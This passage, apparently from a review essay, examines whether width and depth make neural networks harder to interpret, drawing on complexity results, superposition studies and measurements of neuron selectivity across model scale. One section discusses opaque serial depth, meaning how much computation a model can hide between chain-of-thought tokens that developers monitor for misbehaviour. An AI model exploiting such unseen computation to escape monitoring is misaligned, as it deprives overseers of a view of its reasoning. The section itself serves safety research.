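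Most complexity theorists probably believe these assumptions, but proving limits on threshold circuits is very hard. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) still listed as a big open problem whether some problem lies outside TC⁰ but inside NEXP, a class far larger than NL. That question is usually posed for circuits that can be designed separately for each input length, which makes it harder to settle than the one Merrill and Sabharwal rely on.

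Writing out a few intermediate steps doesn't replace depth either. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ if its number of reasoning tokens grows only logarithmically with input length. The model can compute more with longer reasoning, but it has to run many more times.

### What width provides that depth does not

*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) examines how wide a transformer with a fixed number of layers must be to solve graph tasks. The model receives one token for each point in the graph, with a list of that point's links.

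| Task on a graph with n points | Width, with a fixed number of layers |
|---|---|
| Count each point's links | Order of log n is enough |
| Tell one cycle of n points from two cycles of n/2 | Order of n is enough |
| Find two points that link to each other in both directions | Order of n is enough |
| Count copies of a pattern with k points | Order of n^(2−1/k) is enough |
| Check whether given fragments form a route that uses every link exactly once | Probably close to n² is necessary |

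For the two-cycle problem, attention gathers all n links into a single token, and the MLP computes the answer from that token. The last row of the table depends on an unproved conjecture that the two-cycle problem is hard when information is spread over many small memories.

Yehudai and colleagues also sketch a way to solve connectivity at fixed depth, with a width only slightly above n and a small chance of error. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that no polynomial width is likely to be enough at fixed depth. The results differ because Yehudai and colleagues count only the transformer's layers and assume each MLP can compute any function of its token. If connectivity is outside TC⁰, a polynomial-size MLP that solves it cannot have fixed depth, so their construction appears to move the depth into the MLP.

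Their lower bound for links in both directions is a better guide to what width provides, because it needs no unproved assumption. For a transformer with residual connections,

$$m\,p\,H\,L = \Omega(n)$$

where m is the width, p the number of bits per number, H the number of attention heads per layer and L the number of layers. Each point starts with n bits of information about its links, and the model has to compare these lists across points. Attention can pass only a limited amount of information between tokens at each layer. If the width grows more slowly than n, say as √n, a logarithmic number of layers is not enough, however well the model uses them.

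A wider transformer can therefore carry more information at once, and a deeper one can perform more steps in sequence. In practice, though, the lower bound is fairly easy to meet. For a graph with a million points, 16 bits and 16 heads, the bound requires width times depth to be only about 4,000, ignoring the constant factor. The necessary width is also much smaller if each point has few links.

### Can training find these functions?

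Training cannot succeed if no choice of weights computes the function, but the existence of such weights doesn't guarantee that training will find them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats what a network can represent efficiently and why training finds useful weights as separate questions. Nearly all the results above concern only the first.

A network deep enough to compute a complicated function may have weights that compute a simple one. For example, if all ten layers compute 0.49 × T instead of the tent map T, the network still has 20 units in ten layers, but its output is a single tent about 0.41 high, with two linear pieces instead of 1,024.

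Merrill and Sabharwal did test whether training could make use of depth. The input was a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, and at each position the transformer had to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. They trained models on 100 million sequences and found the furthest position at which accuracy was still at least 95 per cent, using the best of several training runs for each size. With n as that position, d as the number of layers and w as the width, the results fitted

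$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8, \qquad n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7$$

The first formula comes from models with 6 to 24 layers and a width of 512, and the second from models with six layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. Adding about five layers doubled the length a model could handle, while doubling the width added only about seven positions. By these formulas, a 24-layer model can handle about 310 positions, and a six-layer model would need a width of hundreds of trillions to match it. I wouldn't take that width literally, because it is far beyond the four widths tested, but the effects of depth and width clearly differ.

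Yehudai and colleagues found no such advantage for depth when they trained transformers on graph connectivity. Their models all had about 100,000 weights and ranged from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40. On graphs with 100 points, accuracy was similar at every depth. The wide models trained and ran much faster because graphics processors process the units in a layer in parallel.

This doesn't refute the theory, which concerns how the requirements grow with the size of the graph. A width of 125 is already larger than the number of points in a 100-point graph. The models may also have found a shortcut, such as checking for points with no links, which would identify many disconnected graphs without following any routes. Shortcuts are harder to find for the rearrangement task because every step can change the answer.

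## Why might added width and depth hide the computation, and why might they not?

Extra units and layers let a network compute functions that a smaller one can't. The counter-argument to sparsity is that they also hide how the network computes them. A larger network has more parts and more interactions. Later units respond to combinations of earlier ones, so what a unit means depends on everything below it. And a function that needs a large network may have no short description. Each of these claims is true of some networks, but width or depth alone doesn't make any of them true.

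### More parts and more interactions

The network used earlier to count paths, with three layers of 100 units, has 30,100 weights and 100 million paths. Doubling the width of every layer gives 100,200 weights and 800 million paths. Adding a fourth layer of 100 units instead gives 40,100 weights and 10 billion paths. If people had to follow every path, added depth would hide the computation much more than added width.

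Added width and depth don't have to hide the computation if the added parts follow a pattern. Suppose we double the width by copying every hidden unit and halving its outgoing weights. The network computes the same function, and its description needs one extra sentence. The copies mainly confuse readers who don't know about them. Switching off one copy removes only half of the pair's effect, so the ablation understates what the pair does. Near copies are harder to spot than exact ones. The number of rival explanations can also grow very quickly with width, as Méloux and colleagues found in tiny logic networks.

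A layer can be easy to describe even when its individual units are hard to label. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every pair of features at once. Each ReLU unit adds up a random selection of the features and subtracts 1, so it responds when at least two of them are on. Every unit is polysemantic. One connected to ten features responds to 45 pairs, so a label for it would not be much use, but the whole layer can be described in a few sentences. To find out whether two particular features are both on, we average the units connected to both. Other features activate some of those units too, but the errors stay small if few features are on at once.

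Training can produce something similar. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 features. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When the loss penalized large errors more heavily, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. An approximation of the weights with three adjustable numbers still came within 13 per cent of the trained network's loss.

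Small networks can also be hard to describe. Elhage and colleagues studied a network with five hidden neurons and found that three of them together encoded five features, in a way that lacked "any very simple explanation".

### How much width do features need?

Superposition is the main reason to expect width to help interpretability. If unrelated features overlap because a layer has too few dimensions, a wider layer should let them separate. How wide it must be depends on how the network, or a person, decodes the features.

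Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider a layer of width d that stores m features, with at most k active at once. A linear readout recovers a feature as a weighted sum of the layer's values. If each of the other active features disturbs this sum by up to μ, the total error can approach kμ, so keeping it below ε requires μ to be about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. The width therefore has to be around k²/ε², times a factor that grows with the logarithm of m. Garg and colleagues prove that no cleverer arrangement does much better. For a fixed error,

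$$d = O(k^2 \log m) \ \text{is enough}, \qquad d = \Omega\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\right) \ \text{is necessary}$$

where the lower bound also requires m to be large enough compared with k. Compressed sensing needs a width of only about k log(m/k), because it searches for a sparse combination of features that fits the layer's values. If the number of active features rises from 10 to 100, a linear readout needs roughly 100 times the width and compressed sensing roughly ten times, ignoring the logarithms.

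A unit in the next layer can't run such a search. Garg and colleagues also show that its bias and ReLU don't greatly increase the number of features a layer can store. But their requirement covers every combination of k features, including ones that never occur in practice. Shi and colleagues give an example in which average performance is much better. Two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, and each is on 1 per cent of the time. A ReLU readout captures about 99 per cent of the variation in each feature, failing only when both are on, while no linear readout captures more than half.

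The theory so far concerns what a designer could arrange. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of them active at a time, and varied the width. In narrow models, some features got a direction and the others got almost none. Above a critical width, every feature had one. With n features and an average of E active, the critical width grows as

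$$m^* \sim E \log\frac{n}{E}$$

which for these numbers is about 265, times a constant that the formula leaves out.

Superposition was present on both sides of this threshold, with more features represented than there were dimensions. The number of features per dimension was highest near the threshold. Widening a very narrow model can therefore make its dimensions more crowded at first, because the model starts to represent features that it previously didn't. Beyond the threshold, doubling the width halves the number of features per dimension and roughly halves the loss. Giving all 10,000 features separate dimensions would still take a width of 10,000. If some features are much rarer than others, the threshold is higher, and the rare features are the last to be represented.

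Some overlap between features may also be worth keeping. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that share dimensions to save space from features that share them because they are related. For example, a model might place the days of the week in a circle, and separating them into seven unrelated directions would lose their order.

### Polysemantic units with room to spare

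Having a unit for every feature doesn't guarantee that each unit will represent only one feature. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that units can become polysemantic, or represent several features, by accident. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, attributes this to the random initial weights.

At the start of training, each feature happens to affect one unit more than any other. Training strengthens that connection, and a penalty on the units' activity removes the weaker ones, so the feature usually ends up on that unit alone. Two features can start with the same favourite unit. If they push it in the same direction, they interfere, and at least one of them loses its place there. If they push it in opposite directions, the ReLU at the output can tell them apart, so nothing drives them to separate. With n features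 and m units, the expected number of shared units is about

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

The three factors are the number of pairs of features, the chance that both features in a pair have the same favourite unit, and the chance that their directions are opposite. For 256 features, their product predicts 64 shared units out of 256, 16 out of 1,024 and four out of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths agreed fairly well with the formula. A network would need roughly as many units as the square of the number of features to avoid this sharing through width alone.

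These experiments used inputs with exactly one feature each, so two features on the same unit never interfered with each other. A commenter predicted that accidental sharing would mostly disappear if features often occurred together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely do, but agreed that someone should test the prediction. They also suggested duplicating a shared unit, adding a little noise to each copy and training further, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. This would need little extra width. If it works, accidental sharing is more a problem with training than with network size.

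### One rule repeated ten times

The tent map shows that depth does not always hide a computation. The ten-layer network's graph has 1,024 straight pieces, but the network has a short description. It repeats one step ten times, doubling the number if it is below 1/2 and otherwise subtracting it from 1 and doubling the result. Someone who reads the equivalent one-hidden-layer network unit by unit gets a table of 1,024 pieces instead.

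An observant reader could shorten that table, since every piece has the same width and the slopes alternate. We can remove this regularity by giving each layer's tent its own peak, at a position c between 0 and 1:

$$T_c(x) = \begin{cases} x/c & x \le c \\ (1-x)/(1-c) & x > c \end{cases}$$

A layer with its peak at 1/3 followed by one with its peak at 1/4 gives four pieces, with widths of 1/12, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/6. Ten layers with different peaks give 1,024 pieces, usually of many different widths, but the ten peak positions still specify all of them. Although the layers no longer repeat the same rule, the deep network is still far easier to describe than the table.

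This works because each layer is simple and passes on a number whose meaning is clear. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for finding routes in a graph has the same advantage, since each round doubles the length of the known routes. Training may not produce such an arrangement. Suppose each layer does something different, and each unit takes input from three units in the layer below. If we know what those three represent, we only have to combine three things to understand the unit. Otherwise we have to trace it back to the input, and by the tenth layer it may depend on 3¹⁰, or 59,049, inputs.

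### Functions with no short description

A network can also compute functions that nobody could describe briefly. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show that ReLU networks can copy any logic circuit. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT, and an AND of n inputs is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_1 + \dots + x_n - (n-1)\big)$$

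Any arbitrary collection of rules built from these operations can therefore be a network.

A short code for a layer's outputs doesn't imply a short description of the function that produces them. Shi and colleagues describe a theorem by Adler and Shavit that makes this precise. Suppose a network must output the ANDs of 1,000 given pairs of inputs, in an order that we choose. If only a few outputs are on at once, a layer can store them with a width that grows as the logarithm of the number of outputs. But the weights must also encode which of the 1,000! possible orders we chose, which takes log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits. Fewer than one order in 100,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter, because there are far fewer short descriptions than orders.

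Some of the information in a language model probably has no short description. No rule leads from Australia to Canberra, for example, so a model that gives the correct capital for each country has to store the capitals one by one. But a list of capitals is easy to read, however long it is. A function with no short description can still be understandable, as long as we can separate its entries.

The fact that a function needs a deep network is also weak evidence that it has no short description. Telgarsky's repeated tent and Krishnan and Mossel's product of square roots both have short descriptions, since a theorem about a particular function has to define it. The functions for which depth is known to help most tend to be highly structured.

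### What does it cost to answer a question about a network?

Barceló and colleagues compare models by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about a single decision. Each input is 0 or 1, and the output is yes or no. Besides linear models and ReLU networks, they consider decision diagrams, which test one input at a time as decision trees do, but can share branches.

| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | ReLU network |
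|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs that would reverse the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the decision, whatever the others are? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | #P-complete | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

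Polynomial time means the work grows like a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and one exists only if P equals NP. Computer scientists expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems to be harder still. #P-complete problems are counting problems that are similarly hard.

In a linear model, it is easy to find the smallest set of inputs to flip to change the answer, because each input has a fixed effect. Suppose the weights are 4, 1 and −3, the bias is −2, and the inputs are 1, 1 and 0. The total is 3, so the answer is yes. Flipping the inputs one at a time would lower the total by 4, 1 and 3. Only the first flip makes the total negative, so flipping that one input is enough to change the answer. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of flipping one input can depend on all the others, so ranking the inputs by their separate effects no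 longer works.

The table doesn't quite match what people mean by transparency. The second question is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people often treat as the model of a readable method. A ReLU network can also be completely transparent, yet questions about it can still be hard to answer. For example, a network can check whether a set of points in a given graph touches every link. It has one input per point, set to 1 if we choose that point. For each link between points i and j, one hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − xᵢ − xⱼ), which is 1 if we chose neither end and 0 otherwise. The network answers yes if all these units are zero. This description explains the network completely, but if we start with no points chosen, the smallest change that produces a yes is the smallest set of points touching every link. Finding its size is vertex cover, the NP-complete problem that Barceló and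 colleagues use in their proof.

Conversely, a computer can find the smallest change almost instantly for a linear model with 10,000 unrelated weights, even though the model may have no description shorter than the list of weights.

All the results for ReLU networks in the table already hold with a small, fixed number of layers, so they can't show that deeper networks are harder to explain. Barceló and colleagues found a difference between shallower and deeper networks by using parameterized complexity, which treats the number of allowed changes, k, separately from network size. Trying every set of three changes among 1,000 inputs takes about 166 million tests, and the number rises steeply with k. They prove that finding the smallest change belongs to a harder class for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. The same holds for networks with 9t + 27 layers compared with 3t + 3,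 for any whole number t ≥ 1.

The theorem supports the intuition about depth, but only for one kind of question. It also assumes that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes doesn't collapse, and that each weight has few digits compared with the size of the network. Six-layer networks can also be hard to explain. Because the theorem compares the hardest networks of each depth, a particular 36-layer network may be easier to explain than some six-layer ones.

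### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask similar questions about a network's units instead of its inputs. Deciding whether some circuit of at most u units gives the same output as the full network on one input is NP-complete. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Keeping networks shallow doesn't make these searches tractable. Under the usual complexity assumptions, no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit that exceeds the smallest one by at most a fixed number of units.

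Some weaker questions are easy to answer. Finding units that respond to one set of examples and not to another takes polynomial time, so looking for a unit that detects a concept takes much less computation than looking for the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues also show how to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one unit whose removal would make the output wrong. If we delete a network's units one by one, in any order, the output must go from right to wrong at some point, because the full network gives the right output and, we can assume, an empty one doesn't. The units left just before that point form a quasi-minimal circuit. Testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the remaining range finds such a point in about 17 tests for a network with 74,160 units.

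The guarantee is weak because all the other units in the circuit might be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods, which also remove one component at a time, often find circuits of this kind. That would help explain why the circuits they find contain surplus parts and change with the search settings.

They also think the gap between matching one input and matching all inputs partly explains why circuits fail on new examples. It may, but some failures have simpler causes. A more varied set of prompts might have exposed the failure of Drori's pronoun circuits, with no need to solve a hard problem in general.

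Worst-case hardness rules out a fast method that finds the smallest circuit in every network, unless P equals NP. It doesn't imply that trained networks are among the hard cases. Programs for other NP-complete problems often solve large practical examples, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the single-input circuit problem into a form those programs accept. But they doubt that trained networks have a structure that makes the search easy in general, because existing methods have mixed results. People may not need the smallest circuit, though. A circuit with 14 units could explain a behaviour as well as one with 12 if someone can say what all 14 do.

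### How much serial computation can go unseen?

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can read part of the computation without looking at any weights. Developers monitor this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. It can show little about a calculation that the model completes between one written token and the next.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how long such a hidden calculation can be. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of basic operations between two points that people can read. It is measured on the circuit of reasonable size that computes the network's function in the fewest successive steps. Multiplying two numbers or applying ReLU counts as one step. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because pairs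 can be added at the same time.

Their example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and a ReLU. The second takes four: one for the multiplications, two for adding four numbers and one for the ReLU. The output takes three, which makes nine in total. By the same rules, doubling the width of both hidden layers raises the total to 11, while adding a third hidden layer of four units raises it to 13. For a transformer with L layers, width D and T tokens of text, the bound is

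$$O\big(L(\log T + \log D)\big)$$

so depth matters much more than width.

Finding the shortest possible arrangement is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits on its length. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limit is 4,490 steps with one billion parameters and 11,662 steps, only 2.6 times as many, with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 steps to the larger model's limit.

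These numbers measure how much sequential work a model could do without showing it, but not how hard that work would be to understand. For example, a network that repeats one rule can have the same depth as a network that does something different in every layer. Width also allows a lot of parallel computation, which these numbers barely reflect and which a person might find just as hard to follow.

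Changing the architecture can have a much larger effect than adding layers. A recurrent network passes its internal state from token to token, so its limit grows with the length of the text. For DiffusionGemma, which revises a draft over as many as 48 steps, the limit depends on whether people can read the intermediate drafts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts it at 608,016 if they can't and 23,571 if they can, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary model. The higher figure assumes all 48 steps, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

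The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the intermediate state alone. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) considers a simpler rule, under which any point where the model outputs only a few bits at a time would count as readable. A chain of invented symbols would then be no more opaque than a chain of English words.

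## Are larger networks harder to read when this is measured?

In theory, greater width and depth can make a network's computation harder to read, but they don't have to, so the effect has to be measured in trained networks. Most of the evidence comes from networks built for accuracy, not to test this question. The larger network in a comparison often also has a different design or more training data, and few studies isolate the effect of width or depth.

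### Counting concept units

Bau and colleagues used network dissection to count the different concepts that had a detector in the last convolutional layer of four image classifiers. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They concluded that deeper architectures appear to allow greater interpretability, although GoogLeNet ranked below VGG-16 despite having more layers. The layers also differ in width, from 256 units in AlexNet to 2,048 in ResNet-152, and more units mean more chances to match a concept. The number of detectors also depended on training. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more than networks trained to recognise objects, and adding batch normalisation (which rescales each layer's activity during training) to AlexNet reduced the number while barely changing accuracy.

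Their test of width was cleaner. They widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and replaced the layers above it with a simple average. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, but the layer had detectors for many more concepts. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. If it added none, going from 768 to 2,048 units would cut the number of distinct concepts per unit by more than 60 per cent. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have reached a limit on how many concepts it can separate, or that more concepts would not help it classify scenes.

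They also compared layers within one network. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, human raters confirmed earlier descriptions of 57 of the 96 units in the first layer (59 per cent) and 194 of the 256 in the fifth (76 per cent). The fifth-layer units, which depend on more layers of computation, were therefore easier to name, but not necessarily easier to trace back to the input.

### What do the extra units do?

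In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) varied the width of networks, in most cases from a quarter of the normal width to four times the normal width, while keeping the design and training data the same. They looked for two kinds of unit that a network could do without. Prunable units can be removed with little effect on the network's output. The activity of a redundant unit is a weighted sum of the activity of other units in the same layer.

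In most of the networks, doubling the width more than doubled the number of redundant units of each kind. In a hypothetical example, a layer of 100 units has 40 redundant ones and a layer of 200 has 90. The number of other units rises from 60 to 110, so the wider layer has less than twice as much to explain. A reader would still have to work out which units are redundant, and those in the wider network may not be obvious copies, because a redundant unit can combine many others.

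To test interpretability, Casper and colleagues generated an image that strongly excited each unit and measured how much neighbouring pixels differed, assuming that smoother images are easier to interpret. They compared quarter-width and four-times-width versions of ResNet18, and quarter-width and normal-width versions of Inception-v3. Width made a difference in some layers, but neither narrow nor wide networks did consistently better. This is weak evidence either way, since a smooth image can still mean nothing to a person.

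### Asking people to predict units

Zimmermann and colleagues asked over 1,900 people to predict, from examples, which of two new images excites a unit more. They collected more than 130,000 responses, covering 767 units in nine image models. The researchers had good reason to expect larger models to do better, because a model with more units has less need to store several features in each one.

They found no such benefit. With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and ViT, the newest designs, scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, but the more accurate models were no easier to predict. When the examples were synthetic images, scores seemed to fall as accuracy rose.

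The nine models differ in more than size. GoogLeNet has 6.8 million parameters and ConvNeXt-B has 89 million, but they also come from different periods and use different kinds of layer. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 come closest to differing only in width. No two models differ only in depth, since DenseNet-201, the deepest, also connects its layers differently. The team tested about 84 units per model, which may be too few to detect a small effect but should be enough to detect a large improvement from scale.

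Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether units that respond to few images are easier to predict, and found no meaningful relation. This is a little surprising, because Korznikov and colleagues found that language models had clearer neurons when few could be active at once. But those models were trained with that limit, while Zimmermann and colleagues looked at units that happen to be rarely active in ordinary networks.

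Automated measures don't fully agree with these human judgements. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that vision transformers usually score lower, which fits the result for ViT, but that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks do too. By that measure, making a network larger may make it easier to read, even if switching to a newer type does not.

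### Neurons that recur in different models

An average over randomly chosen units could stay flat while some units became clearer and others less clear. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found a pattern like this by separating neurons that recur in independently trained models, which they call Rosetta neurons, from the rest. They find them as follows:

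1. Run two models of similar size on the same inputs and record the activity of every MLP neuron.
2. For each neuron, find the neuron in the other model whose activity correlates with it most strongly.
3. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match.

For language models, they used about 10 million tokens of text and four families, Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5, with between roughly 100 million and 30 billion parameters. For vision, they matched image classifiers and similar models with image generators, up to about five billion parameters. In both cases, the number of recurring neurons, R, followed

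$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

where x is the average number of neurons in the matched models and c depends on the families. The language models range from about 40,000 to two million neurons, a factor of 50. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of recurring neurons would grow by a factor of about 10.5 over this range, and their share of all neurons would fall to about a fifth of what it was.

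The matching procedure doesn't seem to create this trend by itself. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number didn't grow steadily with size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's activity so that the inputs no longer lined up, only 20 to 100 matches remained. Allowing looser matches raised the count but hardly changed the exponent. One vision family, DINOv3, did not follow the law, and Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because its training adds a constraint on the model's internal activity.

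### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a simple model of how a network might divide its neurons among features. They rank features by importance and assume that the feature ranked r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score, s, which compares how much of the variation in its best neuron comes from that feature with how much comes from everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature contributes three times as much as everything else combined. A network with N neurons then chooses the scores to

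$$\text{maximise } \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where κ is a constant. The budget grows with N because more neurons can carry more total variation. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so raising a score from 0 to 1 is worth as much as raising it from 99 to 199 for an equally important feature. The best solution is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \ \text{ for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

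and the cutoff, r₀, grows like N^(1/β). The table works this out for β = 2 and κ = 1, counting a feature as clearly isolated if its score is at least 3.

| Neurons | Score of feature 10 | Score of feature 200 | Score of feature 2,000 | Features clearly isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 101 | 0 | 0 | About 50 |
| 1,000,000 | About 10,000 | 24 | 0 | About 500 |

A hundredfold increase in neurons gives only ten times as many clearly isolated features, because much of the added capacity goes to isolating the most important features even more cleanly. The remaining features stay mixed together.

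Isolated features should also be the ones that recur across models. If a feature has a score of s in two models, the correlation between its best neuron in each is roughly s/(1 + s), provided that the models mix in other features differently. A score of 3 gives a correlation of 0.75, and a score of 0.1 gives 0.09.

The observed exponents correspond to a β of about 1.4 to 2, but nobody has measured β independently, so the agreement is only a modest test of the model. The model also assumes that features outnumber neurons at every network size. If the number of features were fixed, a large enough network could isolate them all, leaving no crowded remainder. Dravid and colleagues do not establish how ordinary training would arrive at the best solution.

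### Do the recurring neurons become clearer?

The capacity model predicts that as networks grow, recurring neurons become more selective and the others become less selective. Testing this requires a measure of selectivity that works for millions of neurons, and Dravid and colleagues used a different one for each type of model.

For language models, they compared the direction in which each neuron writes to the residual stream with the output direction for each token in the vocabulary. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is zero for a normal distribution and high when a neuron promotes a few tokens far more strongly than the rest. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average for recurring neurons rose with model size, while the average for the others stayed near zero. This measure covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so a neuron that detects one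 concept perfectly could still score near zero if it passes the information to later layers.

For vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron shared a single visual feature. The proportion of neurons that passed rose with scale among recurring neurons and fell among the others. To check these judgements, Dravid and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Five of the ten images came from just below the top 20 and five from the bottom half of the neuron's range, so the check is weak evidence about moderate responses.

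One example suggests that the difference between the two groups can be large. The researchers chose a recurring neuron and a non-recurring one from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B. Judging by the examples that activated each neuron most strongly, a language model had labelled both as responding to JavaScript. The researchers then used each neuron to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. The label proved accurate only for the recurring neuron, which scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The other scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 from random selection.

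Recurring neurons also became more specialised in larger Pythia models. Their strongest responses were more often to code and mathematics, relative to how common these were in the text. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so extra code can't explain the change. This makes the Pythia comparison a better test of scale than most comparisons of image models, although larger Pythia models are usually both wider and deeper.

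Part of the increase in selectivity could come from the matching itself. A larger model has more neurons competing to be the best match, so the ones that qualify may be more exceptional. The tests on untrained networks rule out this kind of problem for the number of neurons, but they don't address selectivity. The method also covers only individual MLP neurons, so it can miss attention heads and features spread over many neurons.

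### Do deeper language models compute something new?

None of these studies shows what additional layers do. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, using school mathematics problems. They found that layers from around the middle of the network onward added much less to the residual stream, relative to its size, than earlier layers did. These later layers also tended to strengthen what was already in the stream instead of erasing it.

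Some decline is inevitable. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the stream has length 4 after 16 layers and 8 after 64, so each addition matters less than the last. But this would produce a gradual decline, not a sharp drop in the middle.

Csordás and colleagues got more direct evidence by skipping layers. When they skipped a layer in the second half of the model, the layers after it mostly behaved as before, but the prediction for the current token changed about as much as when they skipped an early layer. Skipping the same layer on earlier tokens had little effect on later tokens. They concluded that the second half mainly refines the current prediction and doesn't compute intermediate results for later use.

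They also found no sign that harder problems used deeper layers. The average depth of the layers that mattered stayed about the same across the difficulty levels of a mathematics dataset and as questions required more reasoning steps. They used only 20 examples per level, so they could have missed a small difference.

Finally, Csordás and colleagues used a separate linear map for each pair of layers to try to predict the internal state of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through the small model best predicted one about halfway through the large model. They describe the larger model as a "stretched out" version of the smaller one. If so, the larger model may have few new operations to understand, although each operation could be spread over more layers. But two models can hold similar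 information at the same relative depth and compute it differently. The larger model is also wider, so the two differ in more than depth.

The pattern seems avoidable. In models trained from scratch on mathematics, deeper steps of a calculation did use more layers. The effect was strongest in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers, particularly when the model was trained to predict only the answers and not the questions.

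### How much of the depth is in use?

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the layer where a model switches from computation to refinement, and defined it in three ways. The first is the point where layers start to strengthen what is already in the stream. The other two use the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see what the model would predict from that layer. The table gives the results, as a share of each model's layers, for Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned models on a test of everyday language understanding.

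| Parameters | Layers | Layers start to strengthen the stream | Gap from the final prediction falls below half its maximum | Top five tokens begin to match the final ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 61% | 79% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 64% | 93% | 96% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 58% | 85% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 69% | 95% | 97% |

Each measure is fairly stable across sizes, with a slight rise in the last two, so larger models have more layers on both sides of the transition. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the transition comes after 58 or 96 per cent of the layers, depending on the definition. Hu and colleagues concluded that models leave much of their depth unused, which is a natural reading of the first measure but not of the last. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The measures also did not increase consistently for harder tasks or for models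 trained to write out long chains of reasoning, which suggests that those models reason better by writing more, not by computing more at each token.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) suspected that averaging over all the tokens in an answer could hide a difference, so in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* they used short family stories with a one-word answer. For example, a story might say that Michael's son John has a sister, and the model has to work out that she is Michael's daughter. Longer stories chained up to ten relationships.

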